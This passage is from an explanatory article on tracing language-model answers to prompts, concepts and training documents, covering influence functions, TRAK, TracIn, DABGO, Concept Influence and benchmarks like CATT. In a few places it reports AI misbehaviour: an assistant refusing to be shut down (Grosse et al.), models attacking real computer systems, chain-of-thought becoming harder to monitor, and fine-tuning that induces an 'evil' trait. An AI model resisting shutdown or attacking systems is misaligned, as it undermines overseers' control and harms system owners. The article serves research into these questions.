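Suppose the model is answering the question about Lisbon's tap water and the word "filter" has a score of 6.0. Labelled concepts might contribute 2.5, mostly from one called "household products", while unlabelled concepts contribute 3.0 and the remainder contributes 0.5. Other methods estimate such contributions, but Steerling-8B computes the score by adding them. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept and generate the answer again.

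The split is exact only for the last step. The layers that determine each concept's activity are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer. If "household products" raised the score of "filter", the split doesn't show whether that concept became active because of the system prompt, a retrieved page or the training data.

The labels have limits too. An automated system assigned them from a list of more than 33,000 concepts, and much of a score may come from concepts without labels. Madsen and colleagues count both labelled and unlabelled concepts when they measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts. In the example, their measure would be 5.5/6.0, or 92%, although the labelled concepts account for only 42%.

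To estimate the effect of each input token, the team replaces it with a mask, a token that stands for unknown text, then moves gradually back to the real token and adds up the changes in the score. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so masks were common in its training. Ordinary models were not trained this way, so a mask is an unusual input for them and may itself affect the answer.

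The abstract lists training data as a third thing to which the model attributes its output, but this link is much weaker. The software averages the activations for a passage of the answer and converts them to the format of a search index, which a different model built from the training documents. It then returns the training passages closest to the result. Madsen and colleagues say in the body of the paper that this is a search for similar passages and not a causal account, because calculating the effect of removing a document would take too much computation at this scale. (The mathematics of that calculation involves gradients and is a subject of its own.)

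A training passage may resemble the answer because it covers the same subject, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. The search could also miss a document on another subject that shaped the answer's tone. The search is therefore closer to finding a supporting citation for the answer than to showing what the answer depended on, although most models don't provide even a list of real training passages.

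This design seems to reduce performance relatively little. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of the scores of similar open models, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the reduction did not grow with model size. Whether this holds for models as large as the leading commercial ones is unknown.

### Complete explanations or practical tools

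Researchers disagree about how fully they will be able to explain ordinary models. Single neurons, the basic units of a network, often respond to unrelated things, which has long been an obstacle. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, argues that this obstacle came mostly from fixable problems in early models and from weak tools for studying them.

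*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, most of which represent related ideas. Studying neurons this way could make it easier to see how a model recalls a fact, but it wouldn't show which document the model learned the fact from.

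Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

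Lindsey argues that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason to inspect activations is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour by its models, including attacks on real computer systems, and wants to know what in the context led to it. These investigations resemble tracing the source of a slanted answer, though an attack is easier to notice than a change of emphasis.

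## Calculating the influence of training documents

A removal test for training data would work like one for a prompt. The tester would delete a document from the training data, train the model again from the beginning, and check how the probability of the original answer had changed. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. If θ̂ stands for the parameters learned from all the documents, θ̂₋z for those learned without document z, and f for the log probability of the answer, then

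effect of removing z = f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂)

Nobody can retrain a large model separately for every document in its training data. A single training run costs millions of dollars, and the Chinese part of CulturaX alone has 189 million documents. Even one run per document wouldn't be enough, because training involves chance. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that two runs on the same data can produce models that behave quite differently, so the tester would have to repeat each run and average the results.

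A more efficient method, called datamodels, is to train models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula to their outputs, as ContextCite does with the sentences of a prompt. It predicts the effects of removing documents well, but it can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, so people use it only with small models.

Most training data attribution methods are therefore designed to estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. They require the model's parameters and its training documents, so in practice only the developer can apply them to a commercial chatbot.

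### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from 1970s statistics to neural networks. It starts by asking what would happen if a document counted very slightly more or less in training. The derivation uses three quantities:

- The loss, L(z, θ), measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts document z. For a language model, it is minus the log probability of the text. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n documents.
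- The gradient, written ∇, is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the slope, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum, all the slopes are zero.
- The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter changes. It describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂.

The formula follows in six steps.

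1. Give document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
2. At the new minimum the slopes are zero again, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. Because Δ is small, treat the slopes as changing in a straight line. ∇R was zero at θ̂, so at θ̂ + Δ it is about HΔ. The gradient of L hardly changes over such a short distance, so keep its old value. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
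4. Solve for the shift, Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). With a single parameter, multiplying by H⁻¹ simply means dividing by the curvature.
5. Each document has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n.
6. Multiply the shift by the gradient of f to find the effect on the answer.

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The formula compares the gradient for the answer with the gradient for the document. If the parameter changes that make the document more likely also make the answer more likely, removing the document makes the answer less likely. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other documents, whose effect Koh and Liang call "resistance". If many of them depend on a parameter keeping its value, removing one document barely changes it.

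### The mean of four numbers

A simple example is the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, which is 6. It is the value of θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(θ−x)². The gradient for each number is θ − x, which for 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, and the curvature is 1. For the removal of 12, the formula therefore gives an estimated change of ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which would lower the mean to 4.5. The actual mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

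The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature for all four numbers. Without 12, only three losses with a weight of ¼ remain, so the curvature is ¾. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct change of −2. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n−1) times the estimate. With a million numbers, the difference is about one part in a million, so this error isn't why influence functions have trouble with large models.

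### Approximating the curvature

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating H⁻¹∇f in a series of small steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, and reused the result for every document. But each new answer can require thousands of steps. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists three main ways of extending the method to large models: approximating the Hessian, compressing the gradients and following the path of training.

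*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) approximated the Hessian for models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a method called EK-FAC. EK-FAC ignores curvature between different layers, so the Hessian splits into one block per layer. It builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, assuming that the inputs and gradients are independent. It then corrects the resulting curvatures using measured gradients. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, so its full block would have 256 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores 48 million numbers instead, which the developer has to calculate only once per model.

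EK-FAC misses interactions between layers, and Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the MLP blocks, treating the attention heads as fixed. A document's score therefore leaves out any influence the document had through the attention heads.

The formula also needs a gradient for every training document, and calculating them all would take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. The other compressed the gradients of many answers so that they could all be compared with the training data in a single scan, but there was still only enough computing power to scan part of the data.

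The choice of shortcut affects what the search can find. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage in the unfiltered scan came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The passage shares few words with the answer, so a filter based on shared words could easily have dropped it. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages contained words such as "continue" and "existing" but had little to do with the answer's meaning.

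Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. None of the passages they scanned reached 1 for any of the eight answers whose scores they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The answers they examined therefore seem to have no single source in the training data, which limits what a reader can learn from any ranked list of documents.

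### Compressing the gradients

TRAK, the method from Park and colleagues, shortens the gradients. It treats the model as if its output changed linearly with its parameters, which turns the network into logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with gradients as its inputs. It then multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, reducing millions or billions of entries to a much shorter list. A theorem guarantees that this multiplication approximately preserves how well any two gradients line up, which the influence formula measures. The curvature table for the short lists is small enough to invert directly.

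To reduce the effect of chance, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data. It then sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few training examples. That assumption fits the image classifiers in earlier research better than it fits Grosse and colleagues' results for language models. TRAK needs far fewer trained models than datamodels do, but training even a handful of large language models is expensive, though a developer can use several saved versions of one model instead. Any error in the straight-line approximation of the network also carries over into TRAK's scores.

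### Following the path of training

The influence function uses only the finished model. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the authors introduced TracIn, which looks at how the model got there. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the documents it uses. If a step uses document z with step size η, the loss on the answer falls by about η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these amounts:

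TracIn score of z = Σ ηₜ × ∇L(answer, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

where the sum covers every step t that used z. This requires no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. However, it measures how much the loss fell when the model processed the document, which is a different question from what would have happened without it.

Calculating the exact sum would require replaying all of training, so TracIn normally uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint. This leaves out most of training. For a small image classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did, because the gradients have become small by the end.

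TracIn also doesn't account for how later training changes the effects of earlier training. Suppose a program estimates the mean of the same four numbers by starting at 0 and moving halfway towards each number in turn.

| Order | Estimate after each step | Immediate effect of 12 | Effect of 12 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 2.5, 4.25, 8.125 | 3.875 | 3.875 |

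Without 12, the program ends at 4.25 in both cases. When 12 comes first, it moves the estimate by 6, but the next three steps each halve that effect, leaving 0.75. When 12 comes last, its full effect remains. A method that counted only immediate effects would rank the two cases in the wrong order. The scripted news in the Llama 2 experiment also had the advantage of coming last.

Unrolling corrects for this by carrying each document's effect through every later step. In the example, it would multiply 6 by ½ three times. In a real model, it multiplies the effect by I − ηH for each later step, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and H is the Hessian at that step. The exact calculation requires the parameters from every step of training, which is too much to store for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin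 and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides training into segments and uses six checkpoints. Its method, SOURCE, assumes that the gradients and curvature follow a stable pattern within each segment, which is less plausible where training changes quickly.

Even a formula that unrolls the full training path can misrepresent its steps. Most of these formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each parameter its own step size. Removing a document changes those averages too. Deng, Hu and colleagues accounted for this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), in estimates for a small Llama model during fine-tuning. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate (the size of the steps), but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.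 The remaining error grows with the size of the steps and with the number of steps taken after the model reads the document, so documents read early in a long pretraining run are likely to be the hardest to score.

### Nudging the model toward and away from an answer

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question. Instead of asking how training on a document would affect the answer, they ask how training on the answer would affect the model's predictions of the document. Their method, DABGO, works as follows:

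1. Copy the finished model twice.
2. Train one copy for ten small steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A correction keeps parameters that matter for the rest of the training data from moving much.
3. Calculate the loss of every training document under both copies.
4. Rank the documents by the size of the difference between the two losses.

DABGO relies on the "mirrored influence hypothesis", that a document influences an answer about as strongly as the answer would influence the document. The influence formula partly supports this, because for small changes it gives the same number if the document and the answer are swapped. Ten steps may be too large a change for that to hold. DABGO also simplifies the curvature more than EK-FAC does, by treating every parameter as independent of the others.

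DABGO needs only the loss of each training document, which takes less compute to calculate than its gradient. But it has to process the entire training data twice for each answer, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. They tested it on small models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of old books. After the prompt "Ancient Rome", one model wrote that the civilisation was "centered on the city of Rome", and the document that DABGO ranked first contained the same phrase. The method can also match style. When a model continued a sentence from a war novel, the passage it ranked first was a first-person battle scene from the same book.

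DABGO ranks documents by the size of the change, regardless of direction, so a document that made the answer less likely can rank high. Someone tracing slant could therefore find a critical article listed next to the propaganda it contradicts.

### Asking about a trait

All these methods normally start from one piece of text, but someone investigating slant may be more interested in why a model tends to praise a government. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that starting from one sentence also favours documents that happen to share its wording. Its method instead starts from a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as flattery. Researchers can find such a direction by training a simple classifier to detect the trait from the activations.

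If v is the direction and a(x) is the list of activations in one layer when the model processes text x, then fᵥ(x) = v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts this in place of the log probability of the answer:

effect of removing z on the trait ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵥ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Kowal and colleagues tested this on a known side effect of post-training, in which examples of narrow misbehaviour, such as bad medical advice, make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait, and retrained the model without the top-ranked ones. This weakened the trait in every case, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions for selecting the examples to remove.

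One answer to a question about revenge recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law in passing. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also show that methods that leave out the curvature and simplify further need much less computation. The simplest, Vector Filter, measures how strongly a training example activates the trait, v · a(z). It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a set of real conversations, a model trained on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest scored the same for following instructions as a model trained on all of them, and lower for the "evil" trait (0.8 instead of 2.3 on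 a scale of 100).

But Vector Filter measures what a document is like rather than how training on it would change the model. It sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong solutions, which don't look evil but could make a model trained on them behave worse. A search for slanted documents could fail in the same way if an article was slanted by what it left out.

Concept Influence also depends on finding a direction that represents the right trait. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document can have a high influence score because it and the query share a different feature that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. For example, a direction found by comparing favourable answers in Chinese with critical answers in English might partly represent the language. The documents with the highest scores could then be ordinary Chinese web pages.

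### Assumptions that fail in large models

Some of the errors in these methods come from shortcuts that save computation. EK-FAC leaves out links between layers, TRAK compresses the gradients, TracIn and SOURCE use only a few checkpoints, and searches cover only part of the training data. More computing power would reduce these errors. Other errors come from the theory and would remain even if a developer could calculate every term exactly.

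The derivation of the influence function assumes that one set of parameters is best and that training has found it. This is true of the mean of four numbers, but many different settings of a large network fit its training data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any minimum, so the slopes in step 3 aren't zero. The average loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse Hessian doesn't exist or gives misleading results. The usual fix, called damping, adds upward curvature in every direction, which keeps the estimated parameters close to their trained values.

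Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these problems contributes to the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining. Most of the gap arose because retraining starts from scratch while the formula starts from the trained model, because damping limits the change in the model's parameters, and because training had stopped before the model converged. Treating curves as straight lines and solving the equations inexactly contributed much less, at most a tenth as much in most networks.

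"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions are good at estimating roughly how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one document worse while keeping its parameters and its other predictions about the same. These estimates can help to rank documents, but they don't establish how a model that never saw the document would behave, which is what dependence concerns. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this kind of adjustment because retraining their models would have cost too much.

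The straight-line approximation also assumes small changes. Removing one document out of millions changes the average loss very little, but people who study slant often want to know the influence of a whole class of documents, such as the 3.1 million in CulturaX that match Chinese state media. Koh and Liang describe the effect of removing a group as an open question. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss abrupt developments during training, such as the formation of a new mechanism inside the model.

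Chatbots go through several stages of training, but the influence function cannot represent their order. It assumes that the final parameters are the best ones for all the data together, and after post-training they may no longer be the best for the pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, although many of their example answers came from a larger, post-trained assistant. They say that their scores help explain how a response became available to the model before post-training, not why the finished assistant gave it. Unrolling can in principle cover all the stages, and the main obstacle is the computing resources it requires.

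Finally, Park and colleagues note that the straight-line approximation these methods use assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. This assumption fails for the mean of the four numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. Removing 12 lowers the mean by 2, and removing 6 leaves it unchanged, so if influences added up, removing both would lower it from 6 to 4. It actually falls to 3.

Copies of a document in the training data make the error worse, as copies in a prompt do. Once a model has learned a press release from fifty websites, it predicts the text so well that each copy's gradient and influence score are close to zero. TracIn can avoid this by using checkpoints saved before the model learned the text, when the gradients were still large.

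## Checking data attribution against known answers

An influence score estimates how a model's output would change if the model were retrained without a given document, but retraining a large model to check this is too expensive. Researchers instead train a model on documents containing facts they invented. The model can't have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers know which documents an attribution method should find. If the model is small enough, they can also delete the documents the method picks out, retrain the model, and see whether its answers change.

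### Invented functions and sorting rules

The most detailed test with invented facts is CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced in October 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

In the first task, each fact is a function that returns the same answer for every number. The function f2, for example, always returns v2. The researchers added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. The documents are short texts such as tutorials and cheat sheets, and none of them contains the wording of the test question, "The output of f2(67) is". In the second task, each fact is a rule for sorting objects. Suitcases with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue, whether or not they are torn, heavy or locked. The test question is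 about a valise, a word that appears in none of the documents.

The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each worded differently. In one version of the function task, they also added a one-line distractor for every real document, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". Each distractor copies the form of the question and ends in the right answer, but is about another function.

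If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method places in its top N. The table gives recall on the function task without distractors, where a random ranking would score about 0.02.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | TRAK, less compressed | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
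| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 as the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50. Much of this drop is due to compression, which reduced each gradient from 130 million numbers to 4,000. A version that kept about 127,000 numbers still found half the documents when there were 50 per fact. Because every model trained for about 1,000 steps, the number of passes over each document also fell, from 200 to four.

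Distractors lowered scores more. With them, both versions of TRAK scored almost zero and EK-FAC averaged 0.06. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

BM25 is an ordinary word search that gives more weight to rare words and doesn't look at the model. It found every document in the table and averaged 0.96 with distractors. The name "f2" appears only in documents about f2, so searching for it is enough. This shows that the gradient methods missed evidence that was plainly there. Word search is less useful for tracing slant, because someone who wants to know why a model praises a government has no such distinctive word to search for.

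### Why the evidence gets diluted

Only a few tokens in each document state the fact, while standard methods average over all of them. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then weakens those few tokens further. If the model gives a token probability p, its cross-entropy is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1−p)). Writing s for the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), cross-entropy becomes log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its slope with respect to s is −(1−p). The slope of the negative log-odds is −1, so

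gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

A token predicted at p = 0.5 keeps half of its gradient, and one predicted at p = 0.99 keeps a hundredth. This suits training, because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts, but it hampers attribution. A model that has learned a fact predicts the answer confidently wherever a document states it, so the answer tokens in those documents keep little of their gradient.

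Suppose a document has 200 tokens. The model assigns probability 0.99 to each of the two tokens that state the answer and 0.6 to each of the others. If all the log-odds gradients are about the same size, the two answer tokens make up 1% of the total. Cross-entropy multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, which is 0.01 for the answer tokens and 0.4 for the rest, so the answer tokens' share falls to about 0.025%.

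The repair has two parts. The researchers used log-odds gradients for the documents, and they scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. They tried this on Grad-Dot, the simplest method, which just multiplies the gradient for the answer by the gradient for the document. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, its recall was 0.01. Top-token scoring alone raised it to 0.30, log-odds alone to 0.35, and both together to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes raised average recall by between 35 and 72 percentage points. The table shows three of the six, before and after, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. (TrackStar rescales gradients so that large ones don't dominate.)

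| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

Distractors caused trouble partly because they are short. They have about 12 tokens, compared with roughly 250 for a real document, and averaging over all tokens favours short texts. Summing Grad-Dot's log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised its recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85.

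The sorting rules remain hard even after the repair, perhaps because more tokens matter there. An article slanted throughout may be even harder, since it may have no small set of decisive tokens. The repair also departs from the influence formula, which uses the gradient of the loss that training minimised. High recall therefore shows that a method finds documents that state the fact, but another test is needed to show that removing them would affect the model.

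### Invented encyclopedia articles

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to remove shortcuts like the one that made word search so successful in CATT. Their collection, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles. For each article they made paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep the subject and much of the wording but lack the facts needed to answer the test questions. They further pretrained nine open models on the collection, then asked them about the articles either plainly or in four disguised forms, such as inside a role-play.

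A method succeeds on an answer if at least one correct source is in its top ten results. Even when Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven text-search methods separately for each model and type of question, the average success rate was 37.3%. A ranking model they trained on answers with known sources reached 52.2%. It succeeded on 77.2% of plain questions but only 17.7% of indirect ones, which describe the subject without naming it or require several steps.

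MinHash, a word-matching method, succeeded for only about 0.1% of the answers from the two largest models. It measures how much of their wording two texts share, and a short answer can contain only a tiny part of an article's wording. The eleven methods did not include BM25, which can find a document from one rare name, so this result doesn't contradict CATT's.

Li and colleagues trained the ranking model on thousands of answers with known sources, which an outside investigator would lack. They used 80% of the articles for training and the rest for testing. All the articles came from the same three generators, so the model may do worse on ordinary web pages. FakeWiki tests how well a method finds sources that support an answer, and Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not definitively show that a source caused the answer.

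### Deleting the documents and training again

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also reports a test of how much a model's accuracy depends on the examples an attribution method selects. The test uses FTRACE-TREx, an older collection of 1.56 million training examples with notes on which examples state which facts. The researchers chose 50 facts that a small model, mT5-small, had learned from the collection, and 11,522 examples state at least one of them. For each method, they deleted the 11,522 examples it selected, trained the model again and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell from an average of 86%.

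| Examples deleted | Share of the fact-stating examples among them | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every example noted as stating the facts | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK's choice | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK's choice, with log-odds | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC's choice | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, with both repairs | 28% | 46 points |

Deleting every example that stated the facts did little harm, while deleting the examples EK-FAC chose did five times as much, even though it left most of the examples stating the facts in place. The model had got these facts wrong before this training, but it may have already partly learned many of them and needed only training on this kind of question. That would also explain why deleting the examples chosen with log-odds lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points. Invented facts avoid this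 complication, but a real model has partly learned many facts, so a perfect list of the pages that state a claim may leave out most of what the answer depended on.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar for grammar. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 points of grammar. For instance, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". For each point, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences, set aside those that directly show the construction, and deleted the top 60,000 of the others, about 2.5% of the data.

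Deleting the sentences chosen by influence functions lowered accuracy more than deleting similar random sentences, in all five models and for all 15 points. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences chosen by BM25 did less harm, and so did deleting sentences that directly show the construction, which Dai and colleagues could test for only five of the points. Deleting the sentences that influence functions chose for one point lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points and on any other by 0.3. This is good evidence that influence functions can find groups of documents that matter even though they don't contain the thing in question. By the same reasoning, articles that shape how a model describes a government need not mention that government.

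### One document and one training run

Both of these tests delete thousands of documents at a time, and scores for a single document are harder to confirm. Deng and colleagues check these scores by leaving one document out of one training step and replaying the rest of the run exactly as before. They group the errors in the scores by cause: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and small effects of hardware and rounding. They corrected the largest mismatch between the formula and the procedure by accounting for AdamW.

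Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the error in each score without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors, so an investigator could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

An exact replay keeps the same starting parameters and the same order of documents. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) show in *MathaMAGICal* how much depends on keeping both the same. They trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and scored blocks of training text with MAGIC, a method that follows each block's effect through every later step. MAGIC's scores are exact for very small changes, but over a full run of 30,518 steps the numbers became too large for the computer to store. They grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. Limiting their size prevented the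 overflow, but the resulting scores barely predicted the results of retraining, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22.

Over 100 steps of the larger model's training, MAGIC worked well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. But when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks was never above 0.09. So a statement such as "this article caused that answer" could be correct for one model and wrong for another trained on the same data.

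The kinds of document with the strongest effects were more stable across runs. Worked examples and simple sums were consistently over-represented among the blocks with the strongest effects, both helpful and harmful. After all the worked examples were deleted over a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which must account for some of this difference. For slanted material, it is probably safer to ask about the effect of a class of documents, such as scripted news, than that of a single article.

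### Twelve methods and their rankings

An investigator who can't retrain the model has to choose an attribution method, and that choice can decide the result. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods of four types. Each type compares something different: gradients, the model's internal states, the output of a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or only the words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks each and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 random training documents.

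Agreement between different types of method was low, and the correlation between methods based on gradients and those based on similarity of meaning was negligible. Another test measured how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Across types, it passed 65% only between word overlap and similarity of meaning.

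Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because the test fits a separate weight for each answer and allows that weight to be negative. A method that put the documents in exactly the reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor. Someone using it to trace slant would mistake the documents that made a claim more likely for those that made it less likely, and vice versa.

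The comparison shows that a method that takes little compute can't safely replace a more demanding one of another type, for example when a word search chooses the documents to be scored. It doesn't show which methods are wrong, because it had no known answers to check them against. Most of the 1,000 random documents probably had little effect on any given answer, so even two good methods might rank them differently. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A finding that propaganda shaped an answer is therefore more convincing if the investigator named the method in advance and reports the results from the other types.

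### Pictures made again from the same noise

Retraining tests are neater with image generators that start from random noise, because two such models trained on nearly the same data turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. Researchers can therefore delete the training images that an attribution method ranks highest for a picture, retrain the model, and see whether the picture from the same noise changes more than it does after random deletions.

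Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, ran this test on small photographs (CIFAR-10), paintings (ArtBench-10) and captioned photographs (MS-COCO). They deleted the top 2% of images for each test picture. In the table, 0.5 means a method's deletions changed the pictures no more than random deletions did, and 1 means the method's deletions always changed them more. The scores are averages over four measures of similarity.

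| Method | Basis of the ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Resemblance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO | Resemblance | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK | Compressed gradients | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | Compressed gradients | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | Making the model forget the picture | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | Gradients with curvature | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
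| TIDE | A small network that imitates TID | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The training images that look most like a generated picture are often not the ones it depended on, at least in the first two collections. On MS-COCO the methods perform more similarly, and when CLIP is also used to measure change, ranking by resemblance does best. TIDE takes milliseconds per picture, less time than the generator takes to make one.

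Liu and colleagues deleted the top training images for all the test pictures together and trained one new model, so they can't tell which deletions changed which picture. This limits the test's use for crediting a particular artist. They also caution that scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment.

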